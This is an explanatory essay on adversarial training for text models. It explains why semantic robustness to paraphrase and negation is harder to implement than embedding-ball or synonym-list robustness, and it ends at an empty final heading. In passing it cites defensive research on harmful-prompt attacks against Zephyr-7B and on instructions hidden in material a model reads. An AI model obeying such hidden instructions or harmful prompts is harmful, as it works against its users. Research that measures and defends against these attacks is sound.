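# Semantic robustness training for text models: why it is harder to implement than classical adversarial training, and what it costs

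## How classical adversarial training works on text

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more reliable on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. During training, a search procedure looks for altered versions of each example that the model currently handles badly, and the model learns the right answer for those versions too. Computer vision researchers developed the method in the mid-2010s, and language researchers adopted it almost immediately. On text, classical adversarial training hardens a model against small changes that a program can define mechanically, such as replacing a word with a listed synonym or slightly shifting the numbers that represent the word inside the model.

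People can express roughly the same verdict without sharing a word, as in "The movie was good" and "an enjoyable thriller." *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) used this pair to argue that language research had adopted too narrow a notion of robustness from vision. It proposed semantic robustness instead, which roughly means that a model maintains its performance across changes of wording and linguistic phenomena such as negation. The paper acknowledged that semantic robustness is harder to implement. How much harder depends on how much work the classical method avoids, which is a good deal.

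### From words to a label

A neural network operates on numbers, so a text classifier first converts each word into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. It looks up the embedding in a table that has one row for each word in a fixed vocabulary. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used embeddings of 256 numbers in a classifier for film reviews. Most current models split rarer words into fragments, called tokens, and keep a row for each token.

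A ten-word sentence becomes ten rows. The remaining layers of the network combine the rows and produce a probability for each possible label, perhaps 0.9 for "negative" and 0.1 for "positive". The loss measures how wrong that output is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so the loss here is about 0.11 if the review is negative and about 2.30 if it is positive. Training adjusts the model's parameters, usually including the embedding table, to reduce the average loss.

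An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err without changing the correct answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered". The paper's normally trained model classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but a similar model classified only 7.9% correctly when a search procedure could choose which synonyms to substitute.

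### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole method into one line. Written for text, it reads:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is a training text, y is its correct label, and S(x) is the perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of x on which the designer requires the model to behave well. L(θ, x′, y) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on one such version, x′. The "max" is the highest loss over all versions in S(x). E averages this highest loss over pairs of text and label drawn from the data distribution D, and "min" means choosing θ to make that average as small as possible.

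The inner maximisation searches for the worst x′ by attacking the current model. The outer minimisation adjusts θ through ordinary training on what the attack finds. Training alternates between the two. Neither has an exact solution for a neural network, and it was not obvious that an approximate search would be good enough. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that it is, at least for images. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the highest losses it reached were nearly the same every time.

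The loss on x′ uses y, the label of x, and nothing in the formula checks whether that label is still correct for x′. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial training as a process in which a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces a human labeller. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) train on the original and altered texts together, with the same y in both terms of the loss. Copying the label is harmless if S contains only texts that share it, which depends entirely on how people choose S before training begins.

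### The embedding ball

One classical choice of S keeps the words fixed and changes their embeddings. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) stack the embeddings of a text into a matrix X and add a matrix δ of the same shape. The perturbation set is the ball of radius ε around X, meaning every X + δ for which the Frobenius norm of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most ε. This limit applies to the text as a whole, so a large shift in one word's embedding leaves less room to shift the others.

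The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (here really an ascent, since the aim is a higher loss). Each step computes

δ_new = Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖ )

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step size, and Π moves any point that has left the ball back to its surface.

For example, suppose a text has one word, with the embedding (0.50, 0.20), and the ball's radius ε and the step size α are both 0.10. Suppose also that the search has reached δ = (0.06, 0.01), where the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each number grows, so moving along it raises the loss as steeply as possible. Dividing the gradient by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.10 in that direction adds (0.06, 0.08), which would make δ equal to (0.12, 0.09). That vector has length 0.15, so it lies outside the ball. Projection multiplies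 it by 0.10/0.15, which gives δ = (0.08, 0.06), and the network now receives (0.58, 0.26) as the word's embedding. The step and projection together have changed δ by (0.02, 0.05), which raises the loss by approximately 3 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.26.

Miyato and colleagues took a single step of this kind, straight to the surface of the ball. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a fixed spread, because training could otherwise have made any perturbation negligible by enlarging all the vectors. Zhu and colleagues took several steps and reused the gradients computed along the way to update the model. Training that perturbs embeddings or hidden states without producing an altered text is called embedding-space training, and it is still in use. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, use the same ball and projected step on Llama 3.2,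 a language model with three billion parameters. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' algorithm to a reasoning task, but dropped it on the larger model because of the compute it required.

### The synonym list

The other classical choice of S replaces actual words, so it needs a list of permitted substitutes for each word. Choosing the words with the nearest embeddings is unreliable because they can include words with the opposite meaning. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made embeddings, included "cheaper" and "inexpensive" as well as "pricey", "costly" and "overpriced".

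Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors after they have been trained. It minimises the sum of three penalties, which grow when known antonyms lie too close together, when known synonyms lie apart, and when words that began as neighbours drift away from each other. The third penalty preserves most of the space's original shape. Existing lexical databases supplied 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of some 76,000 words. The adjustment took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", the last of which is not a synonym.

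Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, turned such vectors into a procedure for finding substitutes:

1. Take the eight nearest neighbours of the word in the counter-fitted space.
2. Discard any that lie further away than a distance of 0.5.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, score the result with a language model, and keep the four that fit best.

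They did not replace articles or prepositions. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution* (2020) uses a simpler version, which defines a word's synonyms as all words within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted embedding space, with no further conditions.

Given a list of substitutes for each word, the perturbation set is every combination of choices from those lists. Jia and colleagues base the lists on the original sentence and allow only one substitution at each position, because repeated synonym substitutions can drift far from the original meaning. If each of N words has M substitutes, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions, so ten words with four substitutes each yield 9,765,624. The median film review in Jia and colleagues' data has 10^31. Researchers cannot simply follow a gradient through such a set, because there is no word halfway between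 "found" and "discovered", so they fall back on trial-and-error searches that require far more computation.

### Why the ball came from images

For images, the radius of the ball has a physical justification. Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If every pixel changes by less than that, the camera could not have recorded the difference, so the image keeps its label and a classifier should give the same answer. They also point out that these tiny changes, spread over many thousands of pixels, can still add up to a large shift in the network's output.

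The ball is also convenient to work with. A program can check whether a point is inside it by computing one length and comparing it with ε. It finds points where the model does badly by following the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per step, and it reuses the original label y as the right answer. Zhu and colleagues applied this method to text. They keep δ small to preserve the meaning, and they say explicitly that they *assume* the correct prediction stays the same. They also had a practical reason to use the ball. In their view, nobody knew how to construct altered texts that reliably kept their label without asking people to check them, and the ball made it unnecessary to construct any texts.

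### Where the analogy fails

Almost no point in the ball around a text is another text, whereas nearly every point in the ball around a picture is effectively another picture. A vocabulary has finitely many embeddings, but a ball contains infinitely many vectors, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that almost all of them correspond to no word. *MixAT* (2025) likewise notes that in current language models, perturbed embeddings do not in general match any sequence of tokens. At the radii in common use, the ball may contain no token except the original. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a small language model. The closest pair lay 0.030 apart, while the balls in their robustness tests had radii of only 0.001 to 0.002, so each contained just the original token. Liu and colleagues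 found something similar in training, where mapping their perturbed vectors back to the nearest token left the text unchanged.

Resistance to perturbed word vectors also covers any word substitution that falls inside the perturbation ball. Zhu and colleagues argue that it should cover every attacker who can only type words, because an adversary who can move vectors freely is strictly stronger. But a ball that contains only the original word covers no substitutions, and a paraphrase with more or fewer words than the original has a different number of rows in its embedding matrix, so no radius will include it.

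Miyato and colleagues proposed their method as a way to make a classifier generalise better, not as a defence, since a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. The method cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random noise of the same size cut it only to 7.20%.

Later tests of embedding-space training against attacks made of real text gave mixed results. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested Zephyr-7B, an open language model, with four kinds of harmful prompt. On average, 86% of the attempts succeeded against the untreated model and 7.5% after embedding-space training. *SecPO* (2026), which covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, reports that none of six configurations of embedding-space training improved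 on training with a fixed collection of texts. Robustness inside the ball therefore sometimes carries over to text, but the geometry doesn't guarantee it.

Enlarging the ball until it contains other words brings in words with the opposite meaning, because embeddings place words used in similar contexts close together, and opposites are used in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", whose shared frame puts "hot" and "cold" close together. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline classifier, the nearest neighbours of "good" were "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent", in that order. Any neighbourhood of "good" wide enough to include "excellent" therefore includes "bad", and copying the label across it would train the model to classify a bad film as good. Adversarial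 training did push "bad" down to nineteenth place, but it relied on the review labels to do so, and these separate only words whose difference matters for the task. Sentiment labels would not separate "north" from "south", for example.

Synonym lists fare better, since counter-fitting is designed to remove antonyms and every member of the set is at least made of words. When Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 of their altered reviews to 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment, which still means that readers rejected the copied label about one time in thirteen. Words that are close in a vector space, even a counter-fitted one, can still differ in meaning. In the film reviews printed in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), counter-fitted neighbours turn a "bad" movie into a "wicked" or "naughty" one, and a "waste"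 of time into a "litter" of time. When Jia and colleagues treated all neighbours as interchangeable, then neighbours of neighbours, and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words collapsed into a single class that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Even with a perfect list of substitutes, this method would still replace words one position at a time. It could change "the movie was good" to "the film was nice", but not to "an enjoyable thriller".

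Anyone who wants to train on freer rewordings has to put something else in the place of S, and the objective then makes five demands:

- **Define the set.** The ball needs a norm and a radius, and the synonym list needs a distance cut-off. Both fit on one line.
- **Check membership.** A program can measure a length or look up a word in a list.
- **Sample from it.** Liu and colleagues draw a random direction and scale it to the radius. Jia and colleagues draw a substitute for each word independently.
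- **Search it for the highest loss.** In the ball the gradient leads the way, and among word combinations a heuristic search has to do.
- **Know the right answer on every member.** Both classical sets copy the original label and hope that it still applies.

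## What semantic robustness asks of a model

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define semantic robustness by replacing the two classical perturbation sets with something that allows freer rewordings. In their running example, "the movie was good" is reworded as "an enjoyable thriller", which word swaps cannot produce.

### The classical notions written out

Let f be a model and T its task, for instance deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. A text s is a list of l words from a finite vocabulary V. The embedding function E maps each word to a vector, and x stands for the whole text after embedding. The model has *local continuous robustness* at x if

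f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in Ball_ε(x), where Ball_ε(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε }

This is the embedding ball again, with the choice of norm left to the designer. "Local" means that the condition concerns one text and its surroundings. *Local discrete robustness* imposes the same condition on fewer points, namely those that spell actual words:

D-Ball_ε(x) = E(V)^l ∩ Ball_ε(x)

E(V)^l contains every sequence of l embedded words, so the intersection holds the texts of the same length whose vectors lie within the radius. For a four-word text, it can include "The film was good" but not "an enjoyable thriller", which has only three words.

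Both conditions use f(x) rather than the correct label, so a classifier that labels every text positive satisfies both at any radius. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, instead require the output on every x′ to equal the true label y, so the constant classifier fails on every negative review.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's first proposition is that continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, and that the converse is generally false. The implication holds because every point of the discrete ball also lies in the continuous one. The converse fails, for example, for a network that errs only in a small region between words. No text maps to that region, so the network is robust in the discrete sense but not in the continuous one.

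The proposition is sound, but it guarantees little when the ball contains no word except the original, as in the tests on BERT-tiny. It also does not cover substitutes outside the ball, which may include some words on a counter-fitted synonym list.

### The oracle and the linguistic rule

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska introduce an oracle, written Ω, to go beyond word swaps. The oracle solves a task T on every text to which T applies and rejects all other texts. An oracle for film sentiment labels "the movie was good" positive and "the movie was not good" negative, and it rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto. An ordinary classifier would label the recipe positive or negative because it has no third output.

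A linguistic rule R takes a text and a task and returns a set S′ of new texts:

R : (s, T) ↦ S′, where Ω accepts s and every s′ in S′

The rule may add, remove or replace words freely. The paper's example, a "shallow negation" rule, turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". It does not stack negations, so it never produces "it is false that the movie wasn't good". A paraphrase rule could return "an enjoyable thriller".

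The oracle's acceptance establishes only that a text still expresses a verdict on a film. The paper describes the oracle as preserving the meaning of each new text with respect to the task, but it accepts "a bad film", which means the opposite of the original. Any closer relation between s′ and s has to come from the rule.

A model then has *local semantic robustness* for the rule R at the text s if

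E_(s′∼S′) [ p′ ] ≥ p − τ

Here p is the model's performance on the task, scaled from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect accuracy), and p′ is its performance on texts that the rule generates. E averages p′ over those texts. The tolerance τ is a small non-negative number that sets how far performance may drop. A side condition, printed as min(0, p − τ) = 0, keeps p − τ from going negative, so that a large tolerance cannot set the requirement below random guessing.

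The paper also defines *bounded invariance*, which adds an upper limit: the average must lie between p − τ and p + τ. Semantic robustness is logically the weaker of the two notions, though the paper calls it the stronger. Every model with bounded invariance satisfies the semantic definition, but a model that does much better on negated sentences than on ordinary ones satisfies only the semantic definition. This error doesn't affect the underlying idea that only a drop in performance should count against a model.

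### An average in place of a worst case

A classically robust model must classify every member of the set correctly, while a semantically robust one can make some errors as long as its average performance holds up. Suppose p is plain accuracy, as in the paper's negation example, and τ is 0.05. If a model classifies 90% of ordinary reviews correctly and a rule yields 40 variants of one review, the model needs 85% accuracy on the variants, so it can misclassify six of them. All six could share one construction, such as "it is false that", and an attacker needs only one of them to make the model fail.

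This matters for the second proposition, under which discrete robustness is a special case of semantic robustness but continuous robustness is not. The argument is that a rule can reproduce the discrete ball by looking up each word's neighbours in the embedding space, but no rule can reproduce the continuous ball, because rules produce texts and almost every point in that ball corresponds to no text.

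The argument holds for the sets but not for what the model has to do on them. Discrete robustness requires the same output on *every* neighbour, and the semantic definition is that strict only if p is 1 and τ is 0. The two definitions can also conflict. If the ball around "good" includes "bad", discrete robustness requires the model to keep answering "positive" for "the movie was bad", whereas only "negative" is correct under the semantic definition. No model that gets the original right can satisfy both on that text when p is 1 and τ is 0. Discrete robustness is a special case only if every neighbour shares the original label, which classical training already assumes.

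The definition also leaves some doubt about how to extend it from one text to a whole test set. Read literally, *global* semantic robustness requires the condition to hold for each text separately, so a model that misses every variant of a single review fails. The paper then describes a much more lenient assessment, which compares accuracy on the ordinary test set with accuracy on a collection of texts that show the phenomenon. These pooled averages can hide failures on individual texts.

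In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased questions to 13 language models, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording could change the answer. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and 37.4% on average over all wordings. It would pass the pooled test with τ at 0.01, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Yet on 29.7% of the questions, its answers to different wordings received at least two different grades out of "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing changed 8–23% of their answers, but the change in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero.

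Faghih and colleagues also measure how often a model answers a question correctly in every wording, which comes close to the classical "for every" requirement. These scores were consistently lower than ordinary accuracy. Average accuracy is a reasonable standard when users word their requests more or less at random, but a poor one when someone is looking for a wording that fails, or when the same patient should get the same diagnosis twice.

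### Three requirements under one name

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) defines semantic robustness differently from La Malfa and Kwiatkowska. It applies the term to guard models, which score how safe a chatbot's response is, and requires a response and all its paraphrases to get the same score. This consistency requirement needs no correct label, so a guard model that gives everything the same score meets it.

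Under the negation rule, by contrast, a model that gives the same output is wrong, because the output has to change in the right direction. For a phenomenon such as sarcasm, there may be no original text to compare with, so the model only has to do well on sarcastic texts.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, keep these requirements apart by giving each its own kind of test:

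- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not matter, such as a different place name in a tweet to an airline, and expects the same prediction.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change with a known effect. After someone adds "You are lame." to the tweet, the predicted sentiment must not become more positive.
- A *minimum functionality test* uses fresh sentences with known labels, usually from a template, such as "I didn't love the food."

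The late-2019 version of Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the invariance tests with place names, 34.6% of the directional tests with added negative phrases, and 76.4% of a set of simple negated sentences. With failure rates this far apart, a single robustness score would have been close to meaningless.

The same authors tested RoBERTa, a language model of that period, on recognising duplicate questions, where its ordinary accuracy was 91.3%. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" are duplicates, but "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" are not, because the second question reverses the roles. RoBERTa failed on 98.6% of the pairs in which the passive preserved the meaning and on every pair in which the roles were reversed. Training only on the first kind of pair would teach it that switching to the passive makes no difference,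 which is the mistake it already makes on the second kind.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition can cover all three requirements, because a rule may generate paraphrases, negations or sarcastic reviews. Because the definition is this flexible, calling a model "semantically robust" is meaningful only if the rule is specified.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the answer

Most attacks and defences try to preserve a text's meaning in order to preserve its correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that the correct label can change even when the meaning doesn't. For example, if the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. The same will happen in any task where the label depends on wording, such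 as identifying an author or grading the difficulty of a text.

| Change | Task | Same meaning? | Same correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "why" → "wherefore" | Dating the English | Yes | No |
| "San Jose" → "Denver", in a tweet to an airline | Sentiment | No | Yes |
| "the movie was good" → "a bad film" | Sentiment | No | No |
| "the movie was good" → "an enjoyable thriller" | Sentiment | Roughly | Yes |
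| "the movie was good" → "an enjoyable thriller" | Sorting reviews by genre | Roughly | No |

The last two rows concern the paraphrase that motivates the semantic approach. "An enjoyable thriller" adds that the film is a thriller, so strictly speaking it preserves the sentiment label but not the meaning. Whether it belongs in the perturbation set depends on the task.

Replacing a word with its antonym can leave the correct answer unchanged. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities". It still does if "bad" replaces "great", because the implication depends on the second half of the sentence. Conversely, a synonym can change the meaning, as when "competition" replaces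 "race" in "the whole race of human kind".

Training needs the correct answer to stay the same when the text changes, since the loss still compares the model's output with y. Checking that the meaning stays the same is a convenient substitute, because people can often do it without thinking about the task. But this test is too strict for a narrow task like sentiment, where it rules out many harmless changes, and it gives the wrong result when the label depends on form. The two criteria are closer for a general chatbot, which has no fixed list of labels and may be asked about anything, so almost any change of meaning could matter to the reply.

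A designer also can't avoid the question by allowing only imperceptible changes, as is possible with images. Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so someone always has to judge whether the difference matters.

### Why invariance has to stop somewhere

A model can be too robust if some variants change the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows this for images. It distinguishes overly sensitive models, which change their output when the right answer stays the same, from overly invariant models, which keep their output when the right answer changes.

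For a picture x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different object. A model that gives x's correct label to every picture within a radius larger than ε* must misclassify the picture with that change. With a smaller radius, the model may still misclassify pictures with harmless changes larger than the radius. If the distance measure does not match human judgement, no radius avoids both errors.

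The accompanying experiment used handwritten digits and a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. On 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 of the brightness range per pixel could alter its correct answer. The researchers altered 100 digits within that limit by an automatic procedure and 50 more by hand, then asked 40 people what they saw. On the automatic set, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63% of the images. On the handmade set, it agreed with them on 12%. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another, such as a three into a five.

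Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in text. They trained RoBERTa on natural language inference while randomly replacing words with synonyms, then attacked it with synonyms and antonyms. The synonym attack's success rate fell from 31% under normal training to 10%, but the antonym attack's rose from 56% to 67%. An antonym attack succeeds when the model wrongly keeps its answer. In a related task, another model was 92% confident that two questions about the difference between analog and digital were duplicates, and 98% confident after "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them.

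An antonym does not always change the right answer, so the absolute rates are probably somewhat too high, but the effect is much the same for all the models compared. The trade-off is not inevitable. Yoo and Qi's adversarial training cut the synonym attack's success rate to 20% and raised the antonym attack's by only one percentage point. Chen and colleagues then tried training that pulls a text's representation towards those of its synonym variants and pushes it away from those of its antonym variants. One version cut the antonym attack's success rate to 33%, but the synonym attack succeeded 28% of the time, so most of the protection against synonyms was lost.

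Models can also be too invariant without any robustness training. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) gave a BERT model a passage about Fort Caroline, which the Spanish captured and renamed San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, the model assigned 98% probability to the correct answer. When asked what *Robert Oppenheimer* was renamed to after the Spanish attack, it assigned 99% probability to the same answer, although its training had included unanswerable questions. By swapping names for others of the same type, the researchers could provoke this error on more than half of the questions they attacked. In a sample they inspected, 84% of the altered questions called for a different answer or had none.

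Larger models still had the problem in 2025. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven leading language models on well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often reproducing a memorised solution that no longer fitted. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that the scores of the best models it tested often fell by more than 60% when the conditions of school-level problems were subtly changed. Telling the models to follow the literal wording helped somewhat, but generally lowered their scores on the unaltered problems.

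Memorisation and robustness training can both make a model repeat an answer when the correct answer has changed. Training that only rewards the model for giving the same answer does not correct this error. Semantic robustness training therefore needs examples where the answer must change as well as examples where it must stay the same.

### From the definitions to "harder to implement"

The claim that semantic robustness is harder to implement than classical robustness rests on three premises that each follow fairly directly from the definitions.

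**The oracle does not exist as a program.** Ω never errs on the task by definition, so anyone who had such a program would deploy it instead of training f. Every implementation therefore uses an imperfect substitute, whereas a program can check exactly whether a point is in the ball. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe people acting as the oracle by validating the variants that a language model generates.

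**People write the rules separately for each task.** The task T is an input to the rule because the same edit can change the label in one task and not in another. Negation reverses the label in sentiment analysis, doesn't change it when reviews are sorted by genre, and may do either in natural language inference, depending on which part of which sentence it affects. Each rule also covers only one phenomenon, and a model that handles shallow negation may fail on nested negation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities that users should at least consider testing, including negation, coreference and the order of events, and describe the list as a starting point. In classical training, people also have to make a choice for each task, but they only choose one number, the radius.

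**A set of paraphrases has no built-in measure of distance.** Classical adversarial training searches a ball around the input, using its centre and edge, but a set of paraphrases has neither. The obvious substitute is the distance between sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as one vector. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a distance, with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2 for paraphrases, but notes that the distances vary between embedding models, especially in specialised fields.

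Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance metric is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect metric would always place inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to solve the task, because the nearest example to any new input would always have the right label.

In one respect, the semantic definition is less demanding than the classical one. It requires an average, which can be estimated without searching for a worst case. With 100 randomly drawn variants and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. The extra work is in producing the variants and determining the correct answer for each.

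### Approximating the oracle

The natural reply is that training has never needed a perfect oracle, and that people or language models can supply a good enough one. This reply is strongest for paraphrases, because a judge can tell that two questions mean the same thing without knowing the answer to either. That is much easier than what the definition requires of Ω. If the original already has a correct label, the same label can be used for the paraphrase.

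Faghih and colleagues built such a filter from two language models. One judged whether a paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and the other checked whether the two questions implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two newer models judge each paraphrase independently and dropped any that either model rejected. Its authors then inspected 50 of the paraphrases and found no change of meaning.

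This considerably weakens the premise about the oracle, but it helps less with rules that are meant to change the answer. A judge of sameness can confirm that "it is false that the movie is good" differs from the original, but someone or something still has to work out the new label. According to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), people vary in what they accept as a paraphrase, and their judgements depend on language and cultural context, so human judgement is not a fixed standard either.

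A judge's errors matter more when training uses the worst case than when it uses an average. If 5% of the accepted variants have the wrong label, the average loss over all of them shifts only a little. But a search for the highest loss will tend to select those variants, because a model that answers them correctly gets a high loss against the label copied from the original.

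## Deciding whether a reworded text still means the same

A program that rewords sentences sometimes changes their meaning, so semantic robustness training has to check which variants still mean the same as the original. Perturbing embeddings within a ball requires no such check, because it produces no altered text.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from natural language inference in which replacing a word changes the correct label. "A kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running", so the correct label is "entailment". If a program replaces "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence, the correct label becomes "neutral", because the kid could be a boy. Suppose a model gives the new pair a probability of 0.90 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "entailment". Its loss would be 0.11 against the correct label, but it is 3.00 against the label copied from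 the original pair. Training on the copied label pushes the model towards "entailment", which is wrong. An invalid variant like this is a mislabelled training example, and it causes the largest corrections in models that classified it correctly.

A validity check can mistakenly accept an invalid variant, which may put a wrong label into the training data, or reject a valid one, which leaves out a wording the model should have learned. *Precision* is the share of accepted variants that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid variants that the check accepts. To check validity, researchers use human ratings, similarity scores computed from embeddings, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

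### Asking people

Jin and colleagues' paper introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces the words that matter most to a classifier with near-synonyms until the classifier errs. Two native English speakers compared 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered examples from an inference dataset with the originals. They rated each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average scores were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the inference examples. People gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of cases for the reviews and 85% for the inference examples.

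Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler and asked a different question. Crowd workers saw both texts with the differences highlighted and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 examples for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set as the minimum for a valid example. On the film-review sentences that both teams used, TextFooler scored 3.37, which is about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 in Jin and colleagues' study.

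The wording of the question probably explains much of this gap. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The rest of the sentence stayed the same, so a reader could call the two versions similar even though the praise now reads more like mockery. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to rate sentences as similar when they share many words, and that the ready-made "semantic similarity" questionnaire on their crowdsourcing platform therefore favours synonym attacks. Asking whether the *changes* preserve the meaning makes people look at the few words that differ. The two teams also used different judges and attacked different models, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

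Human ratings are imprecise even with the better question. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular of the five answers.

### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a much harsher estimate by asking about one swap at a time. They collected 100 word swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, showed each swap in a window of 11 words, and asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning. TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47, and 24% of them scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The share above 5 was 13% for an attack that takes its synonyms from the WordNet lexical database, and only 7% and 3% for two attacks that use a language model to find words that fit the context. These low shares are unsurprising, because a word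 can fit the context and still change the meaning, as when "cold" replaces "hot" in "the soup was hot".

Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share q of all swaps is valid, and the swaps are independent of one another, the share of valid texts is

P(valid) = Σ_i p(i) · q^i

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed exactly i words. With q = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two swaps, 1.4% with three and 0.3% with four. Averaged over the numbers of swaps that the attacks made, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, and about 1% of those by the weakest attack. This is the source of the paper's headline estimate that 96–99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

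Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the swaps are not independent, but argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous. Three of the four attacks choose their last swap to keep the sentence as similar as possible, so the earlier swaps are worse than average. Readers also presumably tolerate several changes less than one. The arithmetic supports the first argument. If three swaps have a 15%, 15% and 42% chance of being valid, the average is still 24%, but all three are valid in only 0.9% of texts, compared with 1.4% if each swap had a 24% chance.

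Differences between texts have the opposite effect. Suppose 44% of swaps are valid in half the texts, because their words have good synonyms, and only 4% are valid in the other half. The average is again 24%, but now 4.3% of texts with three swaps are entirely valid, three times the original figure. Ratings of isolated swaps cannot show which effect is larger.

The estimate of 96–99% is shaky, but the conclusion that most of these attacks changed the meaning is fairly safe. If every attack made three swaps, at most 24% of the altered texts could be entirely valid, however the valid swaps were distributed, because that 24% would already contain all of them.

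### When the meaning changes but the label does not

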